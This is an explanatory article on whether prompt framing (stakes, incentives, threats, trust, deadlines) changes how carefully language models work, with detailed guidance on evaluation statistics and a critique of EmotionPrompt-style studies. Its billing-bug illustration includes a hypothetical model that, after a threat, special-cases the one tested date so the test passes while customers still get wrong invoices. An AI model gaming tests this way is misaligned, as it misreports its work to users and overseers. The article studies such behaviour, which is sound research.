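# How stated stakes, roles, trust and deadlines change the care a language model takes

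## What framing is, and what it would mean for a model to take care

People who give work to language models often add that the task matters, that they trust the model, that a better model will replace it if it fails, or that time is short. Such remarks are framing, which is wording that changes a task's stated circumstances but not the task itself. Many users believe that framing changes how carefully a model works, and researchers have tested this belief on exam questions, essays, translations and software bugs.

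Take a developer whose billing program skips the last day of every month. She could put her request to a model in any of these ways:

- "Invoices leave out the last day of the month. Find the bug and fix it."
- The same, followed by "My job depends on this."
- The same, followed by "I trust your judgement."
- The same, followed by "You have five minutes."

The program, the bug and the correct repair are the same in all four versions. If the model produces a better repair for one version, either the added sentence contributed or the difference is due to chance.

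### What reaches the model

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a study of whether promised outcomes improve a model's writing, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) set the temperature to 1.0 for writing, so that repeated runs would produce distinct texts, and to 0 for grading. A developer who sends the plain request and the "my job" request once each, and prefers the second repair, has learned very little, because the plain request might have done as well on another try.

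Many models also write out their working before they answer. The tokens in that working are called reasoning tokens, and researchers often count them as a rough measure of effort.

For a bug like this one, the developer would probably use a coding agent, a program that pairs a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The program sends the model a request, runs any tool the model calls, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all again. Her sentence is a tiny part of what the model receives. The vendor adds a system prompt (standing instructions supplied by the application), descriptions of the tools, and facts such as the date. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents. In one release of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the user's single sentence made up 0.03% of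 the request. Some of the rest already covers how to analyse, change and verify code, and this material changes between releases. So a neutral baseline (the same task without the framing under test) is neutral only relative to many instructions that the user never sees.

Researchers usually test framings on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used a version of LiveCodeBench with 1,055 programming problems. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every test. Essays have no such tests, so researchers often use another model as judge. They give it two texts without saying which framing produced which, and it picks the better one. A framing's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% means that the judges favored neither framing. Zhou and Ackerman used three judge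 models, gave them each pair in both orders and took the majority verdict.

### Kinds of framing

| Kind | What the added words convey | Added to the debugging request |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes statement | What depends on the answer | "My job depends on this." |
| Incentive | A promised consequence that depends on how well the model does | "I'll tip you $200 for a correct fix." |
| Threat | Harm to the model if it does badly | "If you fail, a better model will replace you." |
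| Effort instruction | A direct request to work hard or be thorough | "Check every code path before you answer." |
| Role prompt | Who the model is to be | "You are a senior payments engineer." |
| Fact about the user | Who is asking | "I'm new to Python." |
| Expressed trust | Confidence in the model's ability or judgement | "I trust your judgement." |
| Notice of being watched | Someone observes the work or will review it | "My manager will read everything you do." |
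| Deadline | How much time is left | "You have five minutes." |

Stakes statements and incentives both mention consequences, but stakes exist whether or not the prompt mentions them. If the repair is wrong, invoices go out wrong and the developer may lose her job even if she never says so, whereas the tip exists only because she offers it. A threat is strictly a negative incentive, but it usually comes with a hostile tone and a demand for obedience, so it makes sense to test it separately. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, uses "incentive" more narrowly, for a real change in what an agent receives, such as a larger computing budget or wider permissions, and treats a bonus that exists only in the prompt as persuasion. In the table, incentives include such promises.

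Effort instructions are a borderline case of framing. "Check every code path" arguably changes the task, because an agent that skips a path has disobeyed an instruction. Deadlines are also borderline, because they may change what the user wants. Someone with five minutes may well want a quick patch without a long explanation, so a shorter answer could be good service rather than carelessness.

Prompts in real use tend to combine several kinds. For example, "You are an expert; check twice or you will be replaced" contains a role prompt, an effort instruction and a threat. If the model does check twice, the instruction alone is enough to explain it, and the threat may have added nothing. Finding out which part mattered means testing every combination of the three, which takes eight versions of the prompt, including one with none of them.

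Published experiments also mix framing with instructions. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) compared a trusting and a threatening system prompt for a bug-hunting agent, partly in response to the collections of fear-based prompts that circulate among users of coding agents. Both include instructions to be rigorous, but the trusting prompt also contains a five-step debugging method and some Daoist, Zen and Stoic principles. In the condition that Zhou and Ackerman call a direct effort instruction, the added text also states the stakes by stressing the importance of the competition.

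Deaconu and colleagues took their framings from a taxonomy of how people influence each other at work, and its labels do not match the kinds in the table. Under "rational persuasion", the prompt for repairing real software states the stakes by calling the task critical for system stability, while the prompt for self-contained problems offers something close to an incentive, "full credits" for a passing solution. Their "pressure" prompt gives an order, says that someone is watching, warns of very negative consequences and asks for the highest possible standard. The abstract links framings "emphasizing urgency" to less correct and less secure code, but the "pressure" prompt mentions no deadline, so that result probably does not belong under time pressure.

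### Care and the things researchers measure instead

A model's care can mean the observable work it puts into getting a task right, without implying a feeling. This work includes making checks, taking steps, correcting errors and avoiding shortcuts. WUJI counted such things, including diagnostic steps, changes of hypothesis, self-corrections and problems the agent found that the task hadn't mentioned. Verification effort is the part of care that goes into checking, such as rereading, running tests, looking things up or revising a first answer. It doesn't have to rise with the other parts of care. Over nine tasks, WUJI counted 42 steps by the agent with the trusting prompt and 23 by the agent without it, but the first agent carried out verification in only one task and the second in none.

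Most experiments record something easier to observe. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly where there is one right answer. Reasoning tokens stand in for effort. Judged quality, usually a win rate, covers open-ended work. A few studies also look for test gaming, which means passing the checks on a task without doing what the task asks (many researchers call it reward hacking). The billing bug shows how these can come apart:

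- After "my job depends on this", the model weighs three hypotheses over two pages and then proposes the same wrong repair that it would have proposed in a paragraph. Reasoning tokens go up and accuracy doesn't.
- After "you have five minutes", it changes a "less than" to a "less than or equal to" on a hunch, runs nothing, and happens to be right.
- After "I trust your judgement", it audits the whole date library with great patience. The bug is in the database query.
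- After a threat, it adds a special case for the one date that the test uses. The test passes, so the score counts the repair as correct, and customers still get wrong invoices.

Real data also gives reasons for caution, especially about treating reasoning tokens as a measure of care. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generated the fewest reasoning tokens when told to tell the truth, except for one model on one type of question. Answering untruthfully takes extra reasoning because the model has to find the true answer and then avoid it, but that extra reasoning isn't care. Token counts are also hard to compare across models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), the median ranged from 65 to 928 tokens among models on the same nominal "high" effort setting, and one model used none in 31.6% of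 its calls. Some providers reveal only the number of reasoning tokens and hide the text, so an outsider can't tell what the model used them for.

Even when the text is visible, someone has to read it to judge the quality of the checks, because a simple count would give credit to a model that writes "let me double-check" and then repeats itself. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) separates whether a model checks its work from how well it does so. Raters marked a check as strong if it could change the model's direction, and as weak if it was superficial hedging.

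Even real checking can lower accuracy when the token budget is small. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave a model financial questions under a range of token budgets, using either a single call or a procedure that plans and verifies. With 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% of the questions right and the procedure got almost none, because planning left no room for an answer. From 1,500 tokens upwards the procedure did better, and at the largest budgets it got about 44% right, compared with 40% for the single call.

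Length can distort judgments of quality. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, incident reports were about 66 words longer on average with the effort instruction, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports. The reports also proposed more concrete follow-up actions after an adjustment for word count, but a win rate alone would not have separated this change from the effect of length. Accuracy scores can also hide changes. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes prompts that change which evidence a model selects for a claim without improving its final verdict.

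### The popular argument in four premises

The belief that framing makes models more careful draws on early studies of emotional prompts, which reported gains, and on a good deal of folklore. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The framing changes the result.
2. The stated circumstances cause the change, and not the extra text or instructions hidden in it.
3. The change comes about through more care.
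4. The effect holds across models and tasks.

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true, and how many a person needs depends on their purpose. A developer who only wants a working invoice needs just the first, provided that it holds for her model and her kind of bug. Someone who claims that a model tries harder when people depend on it also needs the second and third, and needs the fourth to extend the claim to models in general.

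A model can take more care without changing the result. An agent that runs its tests twice on an easy bug ends up with the repair it would have found anyway. Su's experiment illustrates how hard this is to rule out. It added the words "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success" to 60 office-type tasks, and recorded verified success, claimed success and token use. With a fixed model and budget, verified success fell from 90% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks that chance easily explains, while average token use rose from 823 to 879. Su concludes that "framing does nothing". That seems too strong, because three of the four task families were at 100% in every condition, so the added words could have improved success on only 15 tasks. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) provides broader evidence in the same direction, finding that verbal incentives of the "you are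 graded on accuracy" type did not shift behaviour in four different tasks.

A framing can also change the result for reasons unrelated to the circumstances it states. WUJI's trusting prompt may have done this, because it includes a five-step debugging method that could itself lead an agent to investigate more deeply. WUJI did not test the prompt's components separately. The usual remedy is a matched control, a prompt of similar length and position that lacks only the element under test. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, included such a control for the wording of a career inducement.

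Wang's results also suggest how stated circumstances could affect a model's behavior without making it more careful. The models played an auditor, and a superior, a colleague, an outside reviewer or the client then disputed the auditor's estimate without offering new evidence. When the superior or the client added a career inducement, the models revised their estimates less and described the inducement as a threat to an auditor's independence. They were apparently responding to the meaning of the inducement. However, a model can resist something that looks like a bribe without rechecking any figures, and Wang measured how far the estimates moved because the cases had no correct answer to score against.

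WUJI's experiments used one model, Claude Sonnet 4, on one codebase of about 3,000 lines, so even a clean effect might not appear in another model or program. Politeness is a useful precedent because it is also a small change of wording that people expect to help. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes improved a model's answers and sometimes made them worse, and that it was hard to predict which it would do for a given question.

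## How to tell whether a framing changed anything

Suppose the developer runs a test instead of judging by a single repair. She takes 40 old bugs whose correct repairs she knows and sends 20 to the model with the plain request and the other 20 with "My job depends on this" added. The model repairs 17 bugs with the plain request and 18 with the added sentence, an increase of 5 percentage points in accuracy.

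That gain is one bug, and it shows nothing. Say the model repairs 89% of bugs like these in the long run, whatever she adds. Its score on any particular batch will stray from 89%, and the standard error is the typical size of that straying. For a long-run rate p and n questions,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.89 × 0.11 / 20) ≈ 0.070,

or 7 points. Two independent batches each stray in their own way, so the difference between them has a larger error:

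standard error of the difference = √(0.070² + 0.070²) ≈ 0.099,

or about 10 points. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. Here that would take about 19 points, or four bugs. A sentence with no effect at all would still "win" by at least one bug in about 40% of such tests.

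Both formulas are in any statistics textbook. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set them out for language models because evaluation results rarely came with error bars. Researchers have been slow to adopt them. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for these calculations and states that one model's scores on two runs of an evaluation can differ by more than the gap researchers report between two models.

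### How many questions a small effect needs

Now suppose that the sentence really does add 2 points. The developer wants an 80% chance of getting a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power. A result is significant beyond 1.96 standard errors, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the true gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If each question contributes a variance v to the difference, the standard error is √(v/n), and solving for n gives

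n = 2.80² × v / gain² ≈ 7.85 × v / gain².

If each framing gets separate questions, v is the sum of the two variances, p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). A starting accuracy of 88.9% is realistic, because Joshi, Sharma and colleagues measured that figure in *Sticks and Stones* over 4,000 neutral trials with 2026 models. For a rise from 88.9% to 90.9%, v = 0.0987 + 0.0827 = 0.1814, and n = 7.85 × 0.1814 / 0.02², so she would need about 3,560 questions per condition, and she has 20.

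She can do much better by sending every bug to the model both ways. In this paired design, a bug that the model repairs under both framings, or under neither, has a difference of zero. Only the disagreements matter. Suppose 6% of answers differ between conditions. To make a net gain of 2 points, the sentence must rescue 4% of the bugs and spoil another 2%. Each difference is then +1, −1 or 0, and its variance is

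v = 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0596.

That gives n = 7.85 × 0.0596 / 0.02², or about 1,170 questions. She has to run each one twice, but the resulting 2,340 answers are still only about a third of the 7,120 that the unpaired design needs.

Pairing helps because bugs differ in difficulty. With separate batches, one framing may happen to get easier bugs, and the test has to be large enough to average out that difference. Giving both framings the same bugs removes it. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference in results is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is large when the same bugs are easy under both framings. The 6% in the example implies a correlation of about 0.67 between the two sets of results.

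The 6% is an assumption, and the number of questions she needs depends heavily on it. With 12% disagreement she would need about 2,350. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (not the Wang of the auditor experiment), compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance between two models of similar ability is usually close to p(1 − p). At 88.9% accuracy this would mean nearly 10% disagreement and about 1,940 questions. One model's answers under two framings should differ less than the answers of two different models, but sampling alone will change some of them.

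An easy way to check whether a framing changed anything is to send the plain request twice and count how many results differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this as a null test, a comparison of two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be noise. If two plain runs already differ on 6% of bugs, then a 6% difference between a plain run and a framed run is no sign that the framing did anything. To show an effect, the framing has to produce a net gain or loss.

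### Repeated runs are not new questions

Writing 1,170 good questions is tedious, while rerunning a model takes almost no effort, so a researcher might run 200 questions 25 times each and report 5,000 trials per condition. Those trials are not independent, because a model that fails a hard question once will probably fail it again. The second failure adds little information about how the model does on questions in general.

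The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures this overlap. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between questions, as opposed to differences between runs of the same question. An ICC of 0 means that repeated runs are as good as new questions, and an ICC of 1 means that a second run tells you nothing. With m runs per question, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

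design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Joshi and colleagues estimated an ICC of 0.51 for their questions. With 25 runs on each of 200 questions, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.51 = 13.24, so the 5,000 runs carry about as much information on average accuracy as 5,000 / 13.24 ≈ 380 independent ones. Treating them all as independent makes the error bars 3.6 times too narrow. More runs per question would hardly help, because even an infinite number would be equivalent to only 200 / 0.51, or about 390, independent runs.

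Treating related questions as independent can also make the standard error too small. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, was three times larger once he accounted for the shared passages. Paraphrases of one question are related too, so *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate its error.

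Repeated runs help more when measuring the difference between two framings than when measuring average accuracy, because pairing has already removed much of the variation in difficulty and a good part of what remains is sampling noise. Wang works out how large a difference must be to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models at 50% accuracy. With separate questions and one answer per question, the threshold is 11 points. Pairing alone or averaging over many answers alone lowers it to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

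Running each question more times lets a test detect smaller gains, but only down to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, a paired test has 198 questions, and the smallest gain it can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower this to about 6.6 points, so reliably detecting a smaller gain would require more questions.

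### What else the added words change

A significant difference in accuracy between two prompts doesn't show that the stakes caused it. "My job depends on this" states the stakes, but it also makes the prompt longer and adds a sentence unrelated to invoices next to the bug report, which may slightly distract the model. Comparing it with the plain request can't rule this out, so the developer also needs a matched control, such as "My desk faces the window" in the same position. If both sentences change accuracy by the same amount, the stakes didn't cause the change.

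Some controls change only one word of the prompt, as when Zhou and Ackerman compared the roles of "world-class" and "skilled" writers. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested expert roles alongside details that should be irrelevant, such as a name or a favourite colour. They also reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance, and criticised several for never running the task without a persona, since the effect of a persona can't be isolated without that comparison.

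A control also has to keep the wording of the question the same. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested emotional wording on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding a surprised sentence before the problem changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points in any of four models. In the version that also paraphrased the problem, accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points in all four. Anyone who had tested only the second version might have attributed the whole drop to surprise.

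Many published framings combine several components, as WUJI's trusting prompt does by including a debugging method. To find out which component matters, a tester can remove one at a time and run the test again. If the advantage remains without the expressions of trust but disappears without the debugging method, trust didn't cause it. When two components have the same effect, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both look useless. Testing each component by itself catches that case.

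The choice of wording is another source of error. "My job depends on this" is one stakes statement among thousands, but researchers tend to draw conclusions about stakes statements in general. If such statements have no effect on average, but the true effects of individual wordings are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, a researcher who tests one wording has about a one-in-three chance of picking one with a true gain or loss of more than 2 points. Testing that wording on more questions would not reduce this error, but averaging over sixteen wordings would reduce its standard deviation to 2/√16 = 0.5 points.

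In simulations by Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often as the number of questions grows, because the intervals shrink while the error from the combined choice of prompt, judge and temperature stays the same. So it makes sense to use some of the budget to test more wordings. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used twelve names and six colours. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, repeated several well-known prompting experiments. Where the original study had used several wordings, they drew one at random for each task.

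Evidence that paraphrasing a question changes a model's answers also needs a control. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases rose to five. But a count of distinct answers can't fall as answers are added. Comparing these results with answers to the original question, asked six times unchanged, would show whether the paraphrasing made a difference.

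### Scores that move when the work doesn't

After "You have five minutes", a model might reply "B" instead of "The correct answer is (B)". If the scoring program looks for the longer phrase, the deadline appears to reduce accuracy. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and attributes much of the reported sensitivity to wording to this kind of rigid scoring. Scores varied much less between templates when a model judged whether the answer was right. A lenient judge could also reduce variation by accepting wrong answers, so less variation doesn't prove that the scoring is better. Vaugrante and colleagues had models put the final answer after a fixed marker, then combined text matching, a judge model and checks by hand.

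Open-ended work needs a judge. A judge that prefers longer answers, as Zhou and Ackerman's did, is a serious problem for research on framing, because wording that asks for more effort tends to produce more text. A win rate of 60% could then come from better work or from the same work with an extra sentence.

Judges may prefer longer texts, so researchers can fix the length in both conditions or compare win rates only among pairs of similar length. They can also adjust for word count statistically, but this can overcorrect. If a careful incident report is longer because it identifies a second cause of the failure, holding length constant removes part of the improvement. A padded control avoids this problem by adding a condition that asks for 50 extra words without mentioning effort, which measures the judges' preference for length directly. If the padded texts win 58% of their comparisons,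 a framing whose texts win 60% has had little effect beyond length.

The judge model also has a prompt, and its wording is another arbitrary choice. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified 50 judge prompts by features such as role, length and layout of the criteria, then tested whether any feature was associated with better agreement between judge models. The features seemed to account for between 26% and 48% of the variation in agreement, but random groupings of the same prompts accounted for just as much. Since no feature did better than chance, there is no known safe wording, and using several judge prompts is a sensible precaution.

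The developer can run that comparison with random groupings, called a permutation test, on her bugs. For each bug, she randomly keeps or swaps the labels "plain" and "framed". She then recalculates the difference, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. If shuffled labels often produce a gain as large as the real one, the real gain is weak evidence that the framing helped.

People who score their own method can bias the results without being dishonest. Someone who has spent weeks on a prompt will read an ambiguous repair generously. The scorer shouldn't know which framing produced the text, and the criteria should be set before the results are in. In *Late but Valuable*, a study of models that have to answer before a deadline, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) fixed their inputs, failure handling and analysis before they collected any scored data, then reproduced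 their estimates with separate code. An independent replication would be an even better check.

### Temperature and time

Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling noise, but it can increase the variance between questions. Zhao and colleagues, Vaugrante and colleagues, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues all used this setting. Miller advises against it unless temperature 0 is what one wants to study. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

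Rounding the chance of a right answer to a pass or a fail can exaggerate a framing's effect or hide it. A sentence that lowers the chance from 51% to 49% turns a pass into a fail, while a drop from 95% to 70% doesn't change the result. Averaging several runs per question at the temperature people actually use avoids this problem.

A hosted model can also change during a study, because the provider may update it or alter how it runs. Vaugrante and colleagues published the dates of their runs for this reason. Barazandeh and colleagues collected responses at one effort setting about 13 hours after those at another, and concede that they can't separate the effect of effort from any changes the provider made. The developer has the same problem if she tests the plain request on Monday and the framed one on Tuesday. She should alternate plain and framed requests and record the exact model version.

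### Many comparisons, ceilings and null results

At the 5% level, one in twenty tests of a useless framing comes out significant. Someone who tries 20 useless framings has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Zhou and Ackerman had 28 combinations of model and task, which would raise the chance to 76% if the combinations were independent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Barazandeh and colleagues planned up to four tests in one study, so they used 98.75% confidence intervals instead of 95%. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a comparison fails. Neither method can correct for tests that a researcher ran but left out of the paper.

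Picking the best of several wordings is a form of multiple comparison, so the winner's score tends to overstate its effect. If eleven sentences do nothing and their errors are independent, the best of them will on average score about 1.6 standard errors above its true value. Vaugrante and colleagues criticise the original study of emotional prompts for concentrating on the best of its eleven cues. They calculated from the study's published results that the average cue improved scores on its BIG-Bench tasks by 4.42% in relative terms, far below the headline figure.

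Picking the worst of several results biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measure robustness by the most harmful name or colour in each set, and the worst of twelve noisy results will usually look harmful even if no name matters. This bias is much too small to explain their largest drops, of almost 30 points, but it could explain some of the small ones.

If a model already gets nearly every question right, framings can look equal when they might not be. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested on GSM8K got 94% to 95% right without any emotional wording, so no sentence could have added more than about 6 points. Harder questions leave more room for improvement, but the results are noisier. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% with separate questions takes about 9,800 per condition, compared with 3,560 for a rise of the same size near 89%. The developer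 also has to choose hard bugs from one set of runs and compare the framings on another. If she keeps only the bugs that the plain request has just failed to fix, any second attempt will look like an improvement, because some of those failures were bad luck.

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the test was too small. When Vaugrante and colleagues tried to replicate the effect of emotional prompts, one model scored 8.7 points higher with emotional prompting on 150 commonsense questions, but they counted this as a failure to replicate because p = 0.16. Their test seems to treat the two sets of answers as independent although the questions were the same, so it loses the benefit of pairing. At accuracies near 50%, such a test has 80% power only for differences of about 16 points or more, so it can't reliably detect a gain of 8 points.

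To argue that a framing does nothing, a researcher should say in advance which effects would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument* takes its equivalence tests from an earlier method by Kaplan (2026), which fixed the bounds beforehand. Kaplan's method also included positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. If a test fails to detect those, its null results are not evidence that a framing does nothing.

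### Large swings on single questions

A framing with no effect on average can still seem to matter a great deal for particular questions. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o 198 PhD-level science questions, 100 times each with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times each with "I order you to answer the following question". The two versions differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, but the difference over the whole set was negligible. These gaps alone don't show that each question has its own best tone, or that a system could pick it.

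Chance produces bigger differences between framings on single questions than most people expect. If a model gets each of 200 questions right half the time, and each is run ten times under each of two framings that make no difference, the standard error of the difference for one question is 22 points. The largest gain among the 200 will typically be around 60 points. With 100 runs per question, the largest gain would be nearer 20, so chance doesn't explain the biggest differences that Meincke and colleagues found. They did not correct for the number of questions, but going by their test statistics, 17 of the 20 differences they list would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 198.

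However, those statistics assume 100 independent runs. The runs were at temperature 0, where the remaining variation presumably comes from how the provider's machines process a request. Requests sent close together may share those conditions, so the 100 runs could provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. Selecting the largest swings also exaggerates their size. Repeating all the runs on another day would show whether the same tone does better on each question, and by how much. A swing that recurs might still depend on the exact wording, and if it disappears when someone rephrases the question, it had little to do with courtesy.

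To exploit such swings, a system would also have to predict which framing will work best on questions it hasn't seen. Picking the best framing after seeing the results doesn't test this, because a model with a 50% chance of getting a question right will do so at least once in six tries 98% of the time, even if the framing has no effect. Zhao and colleagues built EmotionRL, a small network that takes a numerical summary of a question and picks one of six emotional sentences to put before the question. They trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. On five benchmarks it did at least as well as the average of the six emotions used alone, and they conclude that the differences between questions are not just noise.

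Testing on new questions was the right design, but the average of the six emotions is easy to beat. A network could beat it by always choosing the emotion that did best in training, without having learned anything about individual questions. That single best emotion would be a fairer baseline. Comparing the network with a second one that chooses among six neutral sentences of the same length would show whether the emotions matter at all.

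## Stated stakes and emotional appeals

Much of the case for adding "my job depends on this" to a request comes from one paper, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). Li, Wang and colleagues wrote eleven short texts to place after a task and called the method EmotionPrompt. The best known is "This is very important to my career."

The sentences draw on ideas from psychology. The career sentence and "You'd better be sure" were inspired by self-monitoring, the way people adjust their conduct to how others see them. "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence" comes from social cognitive theory, which holds that people who believe they can succeed try harder and persist longer. "It might be worth taking another look" comes from research on how people manage emotions by seeing a difficulty in a new light.

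Only two of the eleven texts, the career sentence and a longer one, say that anything depends on the answer, and the longer one also asks for a confidence score and a short explanation. Another text asks only for a confidence score, so it has no emotional content. "Give it your best" is closer to an effort instruction. An average over all eleven is therefore weak evidence about stakes in particular.

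Li and colleagues tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large up to GPT-4, on 45 tasks. They took 24 from Instruction Induction, a set of easy exercises such as forming a plural or naming the larger of two animals, and scored these by accuracy. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks meant to be too hard for most models. On the BIG-Bench scale, random guessing scores 0 and a human expert scores 100, and a model that does worse than guessing can score below 0. The paper's headline results are relative gains of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench. In a separate experiment, people rated GPT-4's answers to open questions, and the average gain was 10.9%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported all three figures.

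### Where the 8% and the 115% come from

The scores below are averages over the six models. The machine-written prompts came from Automatic Prompt Engineer, a program that generates instructions for a task. "With examples" means the prompt also contained five worked examples. The two columns of relative gains are calculated from the published scores.

| Tasks and prompts | Plain | Average phrase | Best phrase | Gain, average phrase | Gain, best phrase |
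|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Instruction Induction, human-written, with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written, with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17% |
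| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 118% | 213% |

The last column averages 8.0% over the four Instruction Induction rows and 115% over the two BIG-Bench rows. So both headline figures describe the best phrase, which Li and colleagues identified after seeing the scores. A user has to choose a phrase beforehand, so the average phrase is a better guide to the result she would get. The career sentence did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench, so knowing the best phrase for one set of tasks is not much help in choosing one for another.

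The 115% is also an average of two gains, 17% and 213%. The larger gain starts from machine-written prompts, with which the models scored 2.39 out of 100, barely above guessing. The best emotional phrase raised that to 7.47, but the human-written prompts scored 10.16 without one, so rewriting a badly worded prompt would have helped more than adding an emotional phrase.

On Instruction Induction, with human-written prompts and no examples, three models scored higher and three scored lower, on average across the phrases. Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rose from 44.9% to 50.6%, while GPT-4 fell from 80.8% to 79.0%.

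Li and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out false answers, and reported average gains of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness. The two measures have to be read together because a model can score well on truthfulness by declining to answer. An answer such as "I don't know" counts as true but uninformative. With "You'd better be sure", the share of Vicuna's answers that counted as true rose from 77% to 99%, while the share that counted as informative fell from 32% to zero. ChatGPT improved on both measures, from 75% to 80% true and from 53% to 68% informative, averaged over the eleven phrases.

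For the human ratings, GPT-4 answered 30 questions twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an emotional one. Then 106 people scored both answers from 1 to 5 for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. With 106 raters, the scores can measure the quality of those 60 answers quite precisely, but there are still only 30 pairs to compare.

The rating scale also rewarded things other than care. The top mark for performance required illustrative examples, and the top mark for responsibility required "pronounced humanitarian considerations". One emotional answer urged readers to sort their garbage conscientiously. Such advice can score well on that scale even if the model has checked nothing. In one of the two cases where the emotional answer did worse, it used "completely" and "will not" where the plain answer had "generally" and "may even be". Li and colleagues suggest that phrases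 like "You'd better be sure" pushed the model towards more definite language. If so, the phrases changed how much confidence the model expressed, and a careful worker might well have kept the "generally".

### Praise, insults and bad news

A group that included some of the same researchers then tried the opposite approach. *NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, IJCAI conference, 2024) tested ten discouraging sentences, none of them threats, on five of the six models and the same two sets of tasks. Seven belittle the model, with lines such as "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set" and "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?" The other three express the user's jealousy, regret or boredom.

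Wang and colleagues based the sentences on theories of cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs), social comparison, and stress and coping. They expected unfavourable comparisons to make a model competitive. They reported relative gains of 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on BIG-Bench.

If encouragement and belittlement both raise scores, the direction of the emotion isn't the cause. Perhaps any personal remark about the task helps, or any extra sentence does, or the gains come from how the researchers summarised their results. The last explanation accounts for much of the gains. The two NegativePrompt figures are also averages of the gains from the best phrase, and the same calculation reproduces both to two decimal places. With human-written prompts and no examples, the average discouraging sentence lowered accuracy on Instruction Induction from 56.1%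 to 54.4% and raised the BIG-Bench score from 14.3 to 15.0.

Emotional phrases did help on average when the prompt contained worked examples. Their average score was higher than the plain prompt's in 21 of 22 comparisons across the two papers, counting each pairing of model and prompt type once. With the discouraging sentences, the mean over models rose from 59.5% to 64.2%. Because these scores are averaged over all the phrases, selecting the best ones can't explain the gains.

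However, neither paper included a matched control, so the comparisons leave open two other explanations for the results. The researchers drew the worked examples at random, and if the plain prompt happened to get an unhelpful set, every added phrase would look good by comparison. The added sentence also stood between the instruction and the examples, where any sentence might help a model distinguish the two.

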